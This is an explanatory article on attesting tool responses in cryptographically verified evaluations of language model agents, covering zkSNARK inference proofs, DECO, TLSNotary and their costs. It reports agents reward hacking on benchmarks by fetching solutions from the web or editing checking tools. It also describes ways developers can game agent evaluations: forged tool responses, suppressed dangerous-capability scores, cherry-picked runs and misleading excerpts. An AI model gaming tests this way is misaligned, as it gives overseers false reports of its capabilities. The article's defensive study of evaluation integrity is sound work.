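# Attesting external data and tool responses in verified evaluations of language model agents

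## What has to be proved when an agent's test reaches outside the model?

A verified evaluation is a test of an AI model whose result comes with evidence that outsiders can check, showing that one particular model produced it under stated rules. This matters mostly when developers keep a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) secret, because outsiders cannot rerun the test and have to trust the developer's reported score. For simple tests, in which the model receives a fixed question and returns an answer, the developer can publish a cryptographic proof that the hidden weights turn those questions into those answers. But many tests now involve agents, which are language models that call tools such as a web browser or a command line and read the results before continuing. Part of the score therefore depends on data that no model computed.

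Suppose a developer announces that its confidential model solves 71 out of 100 office tasks, each of 20 turns. In a typical task, the agent has to prepare an invoice. It looks up the exchange rate for a given day on a central bank's public web page. It then uses a secret key to query a courier company's API (an interface through which one program queries another) for the price of a shipment. Finally, it uses a shell (a command line) in a sandbox (an isolated machine for the test) to write the invoice to a file. After the last turn, a script checks the file against the correct total.

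The developer is the prover, since it runs the test and wants others to believe the result. The verifier is an auditor or regulator who does not see the weights or the API key and was not present during the run. The harness is the program that feeds the model its context, runs its tool calls and returns the responses. It runs on the developer's machines.

### The cryptographic tools

Almost every method in this field starts from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Anyone can recompute the hash from the data, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. The hash of the weights, written H(W), therefore identifies them without showing them. A commitment is a short value that the prover publishes to fix any kind of data, and the prover can open it later by showing the data and letting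 others check the match. A bare hash doesn't hide data that an outsider could guess, such as a price, because the outsider can hash every plausible price and compare, so the prover mixes in a random string before hashing.

A Merkle tree is a commitment to a large collection. The prover hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To show later that a web page belonged to a collection of a million, the prover supplies the page and the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root from them.

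A digital signature lets a party vouch for data. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the courier company signed its quotes, an auditor could check them years later, no matter who had stored them in the meantime. But TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, does not sign the data it carries, so a client can forge a response that a third party cannot tell from a real one (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

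A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover shows that it knows a private value w, the witness, that stands in an agreed relation to a public value x. For a model, x could contain the question, the answer and H(W), and w would be the weights. The kind in common use, the zkSNARK, is also succinct, meaning that the proof is short and checking it takes far less work than redoing the computation. Allen and colleagues warn that people often say "zero-knowledge" of proofs that are only succinct. Such proofs may leak information about confidential weights.

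In secure multi-party computation, several parties, each with a private input, jointly compute a function of all the inputs, and none learns more than the result implies. For example, two parties can each hold a share of an encryption key and encrypt a message together. The procedure alone gives outsiders no proof, so a verifier who did not take part has to trust a participant's account.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, replaces much of this mathematics with hardware. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and signs a statement of which code ran. The verifier must then trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running whole safety benchmarks this way. In its design, auditors and model providers load the model, the audit code and the dataset into enclaves and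 publish the signed results in a public registry.

### What a proof about a fixed test establishes

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) works out the case of a fixed dataset. A provider has a private model f with weights W and a labelled dataset of N pairs (x_i, y_i). Traditionally, it would publish the outputs f(x_i), or only an average, but could invent either. In this design, it publishes a tuple (x_i, f(x_i), π_i, H(W)) for each question, where π_i is a zkSNARK showing that weights with the hash H(W) turn x_i into f(x_i). It can also publish a single claim (Π, H(W), score), where Π proves that all the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them.

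To produce these proofs, the provider first converts the model into a standard file format and compiles it into a circuit, a list of arithmetic constraints that can all hold only if every step of the computation is correct. This setup yields a large proving key for the provider and a small verification key for everyone else. The provider then runs the model on the dataset as usual and generates the proofs afterwards. A customer who later suspects that the provider has switched models can demand a proof for one of their own queries and compare its weight hash with the published one.

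The provider also has to decide how much to reveal. A plain bundle of proofs contains the model's outputs, which outsiders can search for properties the provider never advertised, such as lower accuracy for some groups of people. However, a competitor can also train a copy of the model on these outputs. An additional circuit can hide the outputs and release only the accuracy, but this takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the code that calculates the accuracy.

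South and colleagues tried the method on server processors without graphics cards, using models from linear regression up to nanoGPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). Each figure below is for one inference.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
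| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Checking a proof takes little compute in all of these systems, but making one takes much more. A language model runs one inference for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, so at 46 minutes per proof, a 100-token answer from nanoGPT would take about 77 hours to prove, or less if the provider makes the proofs in parallel. Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, though without zero-knowledge. It also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights.

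Such a proof shows the verifier only that the prover knows weights with a given hash and that those weights produce the given outputs on the given inputs. South and colleagues concede that a provider could train a model to do well on the benchmark and poorly elsewhere, and that this model would pass every check.

### Agents and traces

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) gives usable definitions of the objects of proof for agents. A tool is a named function from text to text. The core is a function, possibly randomized, that takes the transcript so far and returns an output text and a set of tool calls. An agent is a core paired with a set of tools it may use. It works in a loop in which the core reads the transcript and emits an output and some calls, and the harness appends the results to the transcript before the core reads it again. The trace is the ordered record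 of these outputs, calls and responses. The benchmark literature also calls the trace a trajectory, as in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026).

With one call per turn, turn t of the invoice task consists of these steps:

- The model reads its context h_t and produces an output y_t = F(W, h_t, ρ_t), where F is the model's computation and ρ_t is the randomness used in choosing words.
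- The harness extracts the call from the output, a_t = Parse(y_t). The call might be "get the exchange rates for 3 March".
- The harness turns the call into a request, q_t = Inject(a_t), for example an HTTPS request to the bank's address. For the courier's API the request also contains the secret key.
- The tool returns a response r_t.
- The harness builds the next context, h_{t+1} = h_t ∥ y_t ∥ r_t, where ∥ means that one text follows another.

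The sandbox has a state, s_t, separate from the transcript, which consists of its files and running programs. A shell command changes s_t into s_{t+1}, and the checking script computes the grade from the final state.

### Why tools break the proof

Every step in the list has an equation except the fourth. For the shell, one could write (r_t, s_{t+1}) = Exec(s_t, q_t) and, at least in principle, prove that the command ran correctly, because the prover has the whole machine. The bank's web page and the courier's prices come from other people's computers, which run code the prover has never seen on data it does not hold. The prover therefore cannot prove how they were computed, and has only the bytes it received or claims to have received.

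In a fixed test, the inputs x_i are public, so the verifier can compare them with the published dataset. In the agent's test, the verifier can check only the first context h_1 this way. From the second turn on, the context contains responses from outside the model, and the proof for turn t establishes only that the committed weights turn h_t into y_t. The proof would be valid even if the prover had written h_t itself.

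Suppose that in an honest run the model fails the invoice task because it reads the wrong column of the exchange-rate table and gets a total of 1,912.40 euros instead of 1,284.50. The developer runs the task again with one change to the harness, which now inserts a sentence into the bank's page at turn 9: "The total for this invoice is 1,284.50 euros." The model copies the number into the file, and the checking script passes it. All 20 inference proofs still verify, because the model with the hash H(W) did produce those outputs from those contexts, even though the harness had forged part of the bank's page.

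South and colleagues encountered a mild form of the problem in HumanEval, a benchmark that grades a model by running the program it writes. That outside computation happens after the model has finished, so an inspector can rerun the proved program to check whether it works. In the invoice task, outside results return to the model 19 times before there is anything to grade, and the inspector cannot retrieve the page from the bank's server as it stood on the day of the test.

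Tool responses change scores a good deal, even when nobody forges them. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluator Scale AI found models using web search to look up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of these benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. A prover who writes the tool responses could supply the answers even if nobody had put them online.

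Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity, the assurance that a given program ran on a given input, from data integrity, the assurance that data came from a given source. An inference proof provides only computational integrity. Grigor and colleagues point out that existing techniques for verifying computation authenticate a single run of a fixed program, whereas an agent combines models and outside services over many steps.

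### Who might cheat, and in which direction

The examples in South and colleagues' threat model involve providers making their models look better than they are. A provider claims a perfect score that its model never reached, or it tunes one model for safety, reports that model's results, and then serves customers a different one that performs better. They compare the second case to Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently under test. Cheating to raise scores has been documented on agent benchmarks. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, found that one submitter had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent and had earlier changed the time limits. Another had uploaded the tests folder with its agent, which it says was an accident. A third submitter's agent fetched solutions from the web and put them in a file of its own instructions. DebugML also reports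 widespread developer cheating on a leading agent benchmark, which it found by using its tool Meerkat to search across many traces at once.

A prover also has a reason to forge higher scores on a safety test, and removing data may be the better way to do it. For example, if the test measures whether the agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, the prover could replace the page with a clean copy, and the agent would pass because it had no malicious instructions to obey.

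On a test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, the prover instead wants the agent to fail, because a high score may delay a release or bring restrictions. It can make searches come back empty, or return a timeout at the decisive turn. This is probably harder to detect than a planted answer, since real websites fail too and the trace would look like bad luck to an auditor. The fixed-test proof is also weaker when the prover wants a low score. A proof that some weights score 90% is at least informative, but anybody can commit to a weak model and prove that it fails. The verifier therefore also has to know that H(W) belongs to the model the developer deploys, and that the developer made a real effort to get good performance out of it.

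A prover who wants a high score can also run a test several times and publish only the best attempt, without forging anything. Grigor and colleagues list this "cherry-picking" among the things a malicious host can do, along with replacing the model and fabricating its inputs. A model that solves a task three times in ten has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and the prover can publish a successful attempt with genuine evidence for every step. A prover who wants a low score can publish a failed attempt in the same way.

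The model can also cheat without its developer's help. The Terminal-Bench team calls it reward hacking when an agent exploits a loophole, most often by finding the solution on the internet, and reserves "cheating" for the submitter. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* measures the combined effect of both as an "integrity gap", the share of passes that the agent did not earn. Evidence that a trace is authentic does not close this gap, since an authentic trace may record an agent looking up the answer, but it gives an auditor a reliable record to read.

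Provers also have some reason to be cautious about verifiers. Grigor and colleagues assume a verifier that follows the protocol but may try to extract prompts or API keys from what it receives. The developer in the invoice example could settle many doubts by handing over complete logs, but that would also reveal the courier key.

### The links that need evidence

For the claim of 71 solved tasks to hold, the verifier needs evidence at six places.

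| Link | What the verifier has to know | What a dishonest prover could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights with hash H(W) produced y_t from h_t, with randomness that the prover did not pick | Use another model, or redraw the random choices until a good answer appears |
| Parsed call | a_t is what the agreed parser extracts from y_t | Replace a bad call with a better one |
| Request | The harness built q_t from a_t and sent it to the named server or sandbox | Query a different address, or add a hint to the query |
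| Response | That server or sandbox returned r_t in answer to q_t | Invent the page, the price or the error message |
| Changed environment | The command in q_t turned s_t into s_{t+1}, and nothing else touched the sandbox | Correct the invoice by hand between turns |
| Grade | The agreed checking code, run on the final state of all 100 tasks, gave the published score | Alter the checker, or leave out failed tasks |

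Grigor and colleagues prove that different techniques can be combined to cover different links, provided that the verifier also checks that the pieces form one consistent transcript. The combination is sound only against adversaries that every component proof is sound against. If the developer can defeat the method used to attest the courier's prices, even a flawless proof for the model does not make the invoice trustworthy.

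Some benchmarks depend almost entirely on the last two links. According to Snorkel AI, the tests of Terminal-Bench 2.0 examine only the final state of the container (the sandbox) and ignore the commands and intermediate steps. A prover who can secretly write to that sandbox would not need to forge any responses. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, protects the grade from the agent with a separate offline program. The program holds the hidden inputs, collects only the files that the agent was supposed to deliver, and checks them with a clean copy of the checking code, so the agent's edits to the checking tools do not affect the grade. This works because the organisers run the grader. In the invoice example the developer runs it, so the developer would also have to prove that the grader was kept separate from the agent.

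## How can a client prove what a website sent it?

The developer's machine receives the bank's exchange-rate page and the courier's prices over HTTPS, which is ordinary web traffic inside a TLS connection. The server signs one message at the start of each connection, but the developer holds the keys that protect the traffic and can use them to forge it. A saved copy of the encrypted traffic therefore wouldn't prove to the auditor what the server sent.

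### How TLS protects data

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which client and server agree on secret keys. In TLS 1.2, as Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Authentication of Web Data via Garble-Then-Prove*, describe it, the handshake goes like this:

- The client sends a random number r_C.
- The server replies with its own random number r_S, a public value Y_S, a certificate and a signature. The certificate is a document in which a recognised authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank's domain name. The signature covers r_C, r_S and Y_S.
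- The client checks the certificate and signature and sends back a public value Y_C.
- Both sides compute the same secret point Z, derive the session keys from it by repeated hashing, and exchange encrypted test messages to confirm that they agree.

The public values are points on an elliptic curve. The server picks a secret number s_S and computes Y_S = s_S·G, which means adding a fixed point G to itself s_S times. The client does the same with its own secret s_C to get Y_C. Nobody knows a practical way to recover s_S from Y_S. The client can compute Z = s_C·Y_S and the server can compute Z = s_S·Y_C, and the two results are equal.

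After the handshake, the record layer splits the data into records of at most 16 kilobytes and protects each one with the session keys. The sender encrypts the record and attaches a tag, or message authentication code (MAC), which it computes from the data and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the record if the two tags differ. Each direction has its own keys.

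Two ways of encrypting and tagging data matter here. In CBC-HMAC, the older one, the sender computes the tag from the plain text with the hash function SHA-256 and a MAC key, then encrypts the text and tag together under a different key. AES-GCM uses a single key k for both encryption and tagging. It encrypts the i-th block of 16 bytes as C_i = AES(k, IV + i) ⊕ M_i, where AES is the standard block cipher, IV is a public starting value and ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit. The sender then computes the tag from the encrypted blocks. TLS 1.3, the current version, no longer supports CBC-HMAC.

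### Why saved traffic is not evidence

The handshake signature shows that the real bank took part in a handshake with these random numbers, but it doesn't cover the page. Only the tags protect the page, and anyone who can check a tag can also make one. The developer can therefore open a genuine connection to the bank, replace the page it receives with one containing the right invoice total, and encrypt the new page with a correct tag under the session keys. The saved file would contain the bank's real certificate and signature, followed by a page that the bank never sent. TLS was designed for an honest client and server, as Xie and colleagues point out, so it doesn't prevent the client from forging a page.

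A zero-knowledge proof alone is not enough to prove what a website sent. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) show this in *DECO* with a strawman protocol that they then repair. In the strawman, the prover fetches the data normally and records the encrypted queries Q̂ and responses R̂. It then proves that it knows an encryption key that decrypts every record in R̂ to a text with a correct MAC tag, and that the text satisfies an agreed statement, such as "the price is below 30 euros". The verifier gets the proof, the encrypted traffic and the MAC key.

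This doesn't prove that the website sent the response if the prover has the keys before it hands over R̂. The prover can then encrypt an invented response and correctly prove that the ciphertext decrypts to it and has a valid tag. R̂ does commit the prover to a single response, because nobody can open a CBC-HMAC ciphertext to two different texts, but that response need not have come from the website. The proof also takes a lot of computation, since it has to cover the decryption and hashing of the whole session.

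The same caution applies to newer proposals for agents, such as *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a design for agent identities. It uses a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a proof that a program ran correctly. The program checks the server's certificate, decrypts the response and checks its authentication tag. These checks cannot rule out a forgery unless something else keeps the session key from the prover until the data is fixed.

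### Splitting the client in two

DECO does this by letting the prover and the verifier act together as one TLS client. The server runs ordinary TLS and notices nothing, so the method works with any website. The two parties first agree on a query template with a blank for the prover's secret, for example "price of a 12-kilogram parcel to Turin, with API key = θ", and on the statement to prove about the answer. They then carry out a three-party handshake:

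1. The prover starts the connection, checks the server's certificate and signature, and forwards them to the verifier, who checks them too.
2. The verifier picks a secret number s_V and sends the prover Y_V = s_V·G.
3. The prover picks its own secret s_P and sends the server the sum Y_C = s_P·G + Y_V. To the server this looks like any other client's public value.
4. The server computes Z = s_S·Y_C as usual. The prover computes Z_P = s_P·Y_S and the verifier computes Z_V = s_V·Y_S.

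Since Z = s_S·(s_P + s_V)·G, it follows that Z = Z_P + Z_V. Each party has one share of the secret, and neither can work out the whole secret alone.

TLS derives the session keys from the x-coordinate of Z, so the two parties have to add their points without showing them to each other. They could do this with secure multi-party computation on a circuit of logic gates, where the work depends mainly on the number of AND gates. Adding two curve points this way would take over 900,000 AND gates, not counting a computationally heavy division.

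Zhang and colleagues convert the shares of the point into two numbers, z_P and z_V, that add up to the point's x-coordinate. If Z_P = (x_P, y_P) and Z_V = (x_V, y_V), the x-coordinate of the sum is λ² − x_P − x_V, where λ = (y_V − y_P)/(x_V − x_P). All arithmetic is modulo a 256-bit prime. The conversion uses a small protocol that takes a number a from one party and b from the other, then gives the first party α and the second β, two random-looking numbers with α + β = a·b.

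The difficult part is the division by d = x_V − x_P, because each party knows only one of the two coordinates. Each picks a random number, ρ_P and ρ_V, and together they use the building block to compute δ = d·(ρ_P + ρ_V). They can safely publish δ because the random sum masks d. Then ρ_P/δ and ρ_V/δ are shares of 1/d. Another multiplication gives them λ_P and λ_V, which add up to λ, and a last one splits the product λ_P·λ_V into γ_P + γ_V. The prover then computes z_P = λ_P² + 2γ_P − x_P and the verifier computes z_V = λ_V² + 2γ_V − x_V, which add up to the x-coordinate. Adding the two numbers inside a circuit takes only about 768 AND gates.

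The parties feed z_P and z_V into a circuit for the TLS key derivation, which Zhang and colleagues optimised by hand to 779,213 AND gates. This is the most resource-intensive part of the handshake. With CBC-HMAC, the prover receives the whole encryption key, but each party receives only a share of the MAC key. The prover can therefore read and write encrypted text but can't make a valid tag alone.

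### Sending the query and committing to the answer

The prover now needs the verifier's help to compute a tag for its query. HMAC, the tag function in CBC-HMAC, hashes the message together with the key and then hashes the result with the key again. SHA-256 processes a message one block at a time and keeps a running state, which Zhang and colleagues use to reduce the joint work. The first block contains the key, so the two parties jointly compute the state after that block and give it to the prover. The prover can't recover the key from this state, but can continue the hash through the rest of its query alone. After that, only the short outer hash needs joint computation, however long the query is.

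When the encrypted response arrives, the order of events is crucial. The prover sends the verifier all the encrypted traffic along with its share of the MAC key, and only then does the verifier release the other share. Before that moment the prover can't make a valid tag for an invented response. Afterwards it can, but the verifier already has the ciphertext. The prover then adds the shares, checks the server's tags and proves in zero-knowledge that

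- the traffic is the correct encryption of a query Q and a response R under the session keys,
- Q is the agreed template filled in with a secret θ, and
- the agreed statement about R is true.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a cheating prover cannot make the verifier accept an answer that the server did not give to that query. A cheating verifier cannot make the prover receive a wrong response, and the verifier learns only the template, the server's name, whether the statement is true, and the lengths of the messages. These guarantees assume that the server is honest, that recovering s_S from s_S·G is infeasible, that the core function inside SHA-256 behaves like a random function, and that the underlying protocols for joint computation and zero-knowledge proofs are secure. They also require that at most one of the two parties cheats, because a prover and verifier who collude have the whole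 key between them and can forge the session.

Once the verifier has released its share of the keys, the saved session looks the same as a forged one. Only the verifier knows that the commitment came first, so a later auditor has to take its word. DECO, by Zhang and colleagues, was designed partly for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can't take part in a joint computation. Independent servers act as verifiers for the contract and sign the result. In TLS attestation, such a server is called a notary, and splitting the keys with it is called MPC mode. The contract has to trust the notary not to lie, but the notary never sees the private data. A contract can also ask several notaries and accept the majority's answer.

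Either party can also abort the protocol. With CBC-HMAC, the prover has the encryption key from the start, so it can read the response before committing to it. A developer can therefore cherry-pick responses to a single call by dropping the connection and asking again when it dislikes the courier's answer. To detect this, the auditor would need the notary to report how many sessions the developer started and abandoned.

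An agent also often needs to make several requests in a row, each depending on the last answer. DECO can keep one session open, but the parties then have to check each incoming tag jointly, and the prover must first commit to the tag it received so that it can't use the verifier's help to forge new ones. Alternatively, the harness can open a new connection for each call, which requires a new handshake.

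If the response repeats the question, evidence about the response is enough. Joint work on the query is then unnecessary, and the prover can have the keys for outgoing traffic straight after the handshake. The courier's quote meets this condition if it states the weight and destination, and the bank's page probably does too, by listing its dates. But if an API returns only a number, the auditor can't tell which question it answers, so the prover has to prove the request as well.

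### Why AES-GCM needs an extra commitment

The argument so far depends on a ciphertext having only one valid decryption. With CBC-HMAC this holds because a second text with the same tag would be a collision in SHA-256. The GCM tag is weaker in this respect. It is a polynomial whose coefficients are the encrypted blocks, evaluated at a secret point h = AES(k, 0) and masked with one more AES output. The tag stops anyone who doesn't know k from forging records, but Zhang and colleagues warn that someone who knows k can find a different key k′ under which the same ciphertext passes the tag check and decrypts to a different plaintext.

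In DECO, the prover learns the full key after handing over the ciphertext, but it could still lie about its own share and decrypt the courier's response under k′. To prevent this, the prover must commit to its key share by publishing a hash of it before the verifier releases the other share. The later proof must show that the decryption key matches this commitment.

*Proxying Is Enough* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a related weakness when the verifier only relays the traffic. It defines a property called context unforgeability, which is enough to protect the data when the server's response is fixed in advance, and shows that AES-GCM lacks this property while ChaCha20-Poly1305, another cipher used in TLS, has it. Commercial versions of DECO seem to have kept the explicit commitment. Chainlink, which has built DECO into its products, describes a protocol in its undated post *DECO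 Research Series #2* that leaves both parties with a commitment to the session key.

TLS 1.3 makes this more important because it drops CBC-HMAC, so DECO can only use GCM. TLS 1.3 also encrypts most of the handshake, including the certificate, and decrypting that jointly would take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving the prover the handshake keys, which TLS 1.3 derives independently of the keys for the data. They did not build the TLS 1.3 version of DECO. *DiStefano*, a later system, is designed specifically for TLS 1.3.

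### Showing only part of a response

The simplest way to use the committed session is to reveal the encryption key, so that the verifier can decrypt everything and check the tags. This is fine for the bank's public page, and it gives the auditor the exact text that should appear in the model's next context. For the courier, though, it would expose the API key in the request and any account details in the response.

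Selective disclosure, which Zhang and colleagues call selective opening, lets the prover show some parts of a session and hide others. Proving in zero-knowledge that a full CBC-HMAC record decrypts to a given text normally requires proving about 1,024 AES operations, one for each 16-byte block. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to 3. The prover sends the record's text openly and proves, without revealing the encryption key, only that the last three ciphertext blocks encrypt the text's tag. The verifier, who by now has the MAC key, computes the tag from the text and checks that the two match. A different text would have a different tag, so the other blocks need no proof.

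This trick reveals the whole record. To hide part of it, such as an API key, the prover can use the running state of SHA-256 again. It shows the state just before and after the secret block and proves that some hidden block leads from one to the other, which takes a single hash step inside the proof. As with any bare hash, this protects only secrets that nobody can guess. An account balance can be guessed, so the prover has to hide everything before or after it as well, which can take up to about 256 hash steps.

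Unlike CBC-HMAC, GCM is more efficient for revealing single blocks than whole records. Each 16-byte block has its own encryption mask, so the proof for one block needs only 3 AES operations and one hash, which connects the key to the earlier commitment. Zhang and colleagues count 514 AES operations to reveal a whole record. That is a substantial amount of computation for a developer who wants to show a full page but keep the key hidden, and TLS 1.3 doesn't support CBC-HMAC.

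### Genuine words in the wrong place

A client that is allowed to reveal just part of a response can cheat by choosing a misleading fragment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants to show that his bank balance is above $1,000 when it isn't. During the TLS session, he sends the bank's customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, then opens his list of pending messages. The bank's server sends his text back, and he reveals only that fragment. The fragment came from the bank, but it lacks context integrity because it doesn't appear in the part of the response where the verifier expects it.

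For an agent the trick can be even simpler. Suppose the courier's API answers with JSON, a common text format that arranges data in named fields, and returns

`{"quotes": [{"service": "economy", "price": 9.80}, {"service": "express", "price": 24.60}]}`

The task asks for express delivery, but the model puts the economy price on the invoice. Prices change daily, so the checking script has to take the correct one from the attested response. The developer reveals only the economy price, as the fragment `"price": 9.80`, and claims that it is the express price, so the wrong invoice passes. Unlike Bob, the developer didn't have to plant anything. This matters wherever a trace shows excerpts, and Grigor and colleagues let the party that hosts an agent disclose chosen portions of the agent's attested sessions.

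To rule this out completely, the prover could prove in zero knowledge that it parsed the whole response and that the fragment sits on an allowed branch of the resulting tree. For the courier, this would be the price field inside the object whose service is "express". Such a proof would be slow for a long response, so Zhang and colleagues split the work into two stages. The prover first parses the response R on its own machine, without proving anything, and picks out a much shorter string R′. It then proves that R′ has an agreed relation to R and that the revealed fragment has the right position in R′. The scheme is correct if these two checks together always give the same answer as parsing all of R.

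How short R′ can be depends on the data format. If a field name can occur only once in the response, R′ is just the field itself, and the prover only has to show that R′ occurs in R and parses as a name with a value. This check also rejects Bob's planted text if the format adds a character to quotation marks inside a message, as JSON does with a backslash, because the text then no longer parses as a field. In JSON, however, the same name can occur in different objects, as "price" does in the courier's answer. The prover can then use as R′ the beginning of the response up to and including the relevant object, which is enough to determine which object the price belongs to.

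The same problem arises in requests. Web requests often carry their parameters as a line such as `weight=12&service=express&key=...`, and the developer has good reason to hide the key. But a developer who can hide any text can also hide an additional `&service=economy` along with the key, which changes the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a proof that the hidden text contains neither "&" nor "=", so that it can only be a single value.

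All of this has to fit each website's format. A system that attests stock prices needs only a few rules, but an agent browsing freely may visit hundreds of sites that nobody has written rules for. If a page contains no secrets, the developer can avoid the problem by revealing the whole response. Otherwise, the auditor should probably refuse excerpts from formats it hasn't examined.

### What it costs

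Zhang and colleagues ran the prover and verifier on two cloud machines with 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory each. In the local test, both machines were in the same region, about 1 millisecond apart. In the long-distance test, they were in Ohio and Oregon, with a round trip of 67 milliseconds. The protocol's offline phase depends on neither the query nor the website, so the parties can complete it before connecting. The online phase has to happen during the TLS session. The figures below are average times in seconds.

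| Step | Local, online | Local, offline | Long-distance, online | Long-distance, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party handshake (TLS 1.2) | 0.37 | 1.67 | 2.85 | 10.29 |
| Query with CBC-HMAC | 0.13 | 0.16 | 2.52 | 3.19 |
| 256-byte query with GCM | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 12.01 |
| 2 KB query with GCM | 0.20 | 1.48 | 9.09 | 18.50 |

Joint computation takes many rounds of messages, so the distance between the parties affects its running time more than their processing speed does. With GCM, the time also grows with the length of the query, because the parties encrypt every block of it together. This would slow agents that send long search requests or post documents more than agents that look up a price.

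The zero-knowledge proofs take additional time. The most complex application that Zhang and colleagues built was a binary option, a bet on whether a stock will reach a certain price. The winner proves that the price from a stock API is at or above the target without revealing the stock or the target. Generating the proof took 12.97 seconds and 1.78 GB of memory, and checking it took 0.01 seconds. The whole protocol took 13.77 seconds locally and 18.64 seconds over the long distance. These totals are for CBC-HMAC and exclude the offline phase, which would add 13.5 seconds over the long distance.

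In another test, closer to what an agent evaluation needs, the prover revealed 24 GCM blocks (384 bytes) of a session to prove the price of an online order, and the proof took 12.68 seconds. At the same rate, a 16 KB page would take about nine minutes. Proof systems have improved a lot since then, but the test shows why Allen and colleagues, whose survey was co-written by two of DECO's inventors, recommend protocols of this kind for relatively simple statements, such as a person's age or credit score.

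Xie and colleagues measured DECO again in 2024. Its code isn't public, so they rebuilt the joint computation with the fastest software they could find and left out everything else, which makes their result a lower bound. On a connection with 100 megabits per second and a 50-millisecond round trip, a session with 2 KB of data took 51.6 seconds and 475.7 MB of traffic between prover and verifier. Sending that traffic accounts for about 38 of the 51.6 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues had about ten times as much bandwidth in their long-distance test. On a fast local network, Xie and colleagues' session took 11.2 seconds.

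If each of the 100 invoice tasks makes one call to the bank and one to the courier, the developer needs 200 sessions. At 2 KB each, these sessions use about 95 GB of traffic and take almost three hours when run one after another, not counting any proofs about the contents. A regulator could accept this for an important test, but an agent that waits nearly a minute for each response might exceed time limits it would otherwise have met, and the attestation itself would then lower its score. Preparing the offline phase in advance would shorten this wait.

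Newer designs need much less time and traffic. The online phase of *DiStefano* takes less than a second and at most 80 KB of traffic. Xie and colleagues report 33.3 MB and 4.9 seconds for the 2 KB session with their own protocol, which replaces the most resource-intensive kind of joint computation. Zhang and colleagues had already described a variant of DECO in which the verifier relays the traffic and the joint computation ends with the handshake.

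## What do TLSNotary's two modes do, and what do they cost?

TLSNotary is an open-source program that offers both arrangements. In MPC mode, the prover and verifier together act as one TLS client, as in DECO. In proxy mode, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic, and the prover then shows that its keys match the recorded session.

TLSNotary is older than DECO. According to the project's own history, Dan Smidt proposed it on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013 so that people who paid for bitcoins by bank transfer could prove the payment in a dispute. The first version, released in June 2014, relied on the MD5 and SHA-1 hash functions that older versions of TLS used to derive keys, and it stopped working as websites moved to TLS 1.2. After DECO showed how to handle newer versions of TLS, a team at the Ethereum Foundation rebuilt the program in Rust, starting in 2022. The latest release listed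 in TLSNotary's archive is Beta 1, whose announcement is dated 14 November 2026.

TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, according to its *Introduction*. *TLSNotary*, the roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab behind the project, listed the work on TLS 1.3 as paused in May 2026. TLSNotary therefore can't attest a page that an agent gets from a site that accepts only TLS 1.3. This was a small problem in 2024, when Xie and colleagues put the share of websites using TLS 1.2 at 77 to 79%, but it will probably grow. How's My SSL?, a service that rates the security of TLS clients, announced in *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) that it would mark TLS 1.2 connections as "Bad" from 14 December 2026.

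Overhead doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to supporting TLS 1.3. Xie and colleagues estimate that in their protocol, its handshake needs 21 jointly computed hash steps, compared with 14 for TLS 1.2, and about 1.5 times as much traffic. Handshakes designed to resist quantum computers are harder to support, and the Ethereum project IPTF describes running them inside a joint computation as an unsolved problem.

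### How MPC mode works

Suppose the developer wants to attest the courier's quote, and a notary takes part in the session because the auditor can't. Xie and colleagues describe a protocol with broadly the same structure as TLSNotary's MPC mode. It goes like this:

1. Before connecting to the courier, the developer and the notary exchange the data they need for the joint computation. In TLSNotary, the developer uploads about 30 MB at this stage.
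2. They carry out the three-party handshake, in which the developer has the secret s_P and the notary has s_V, and derive the session keys jointly. Neither of them holds a whole key while the session lasts.
3. They encrypt the request, which contains the developer's API key. AES-GCM hides each 16-byte block M_i by adding a mask Z_i. The joint computation gives the developer a share A_i of the mask and the notary a share B_i, with A_i ⊕ B_i = Z_i. The developer sends A_i ⊕ M_i to the notary, which adds B_i and gets the ciphertext M_i ⊕ Z_i without learning M_i.
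4. They compute the authentication tag from shares in a similar way, and the developer sends the encrypted request to the courier.
5. The courier replies. The developer can't read the reply yet, and forwards it to the notary.
6. The notary reveals s_V. The developer recomputes all the keys, decrypts the quote and checks that the notary behaved correctly.
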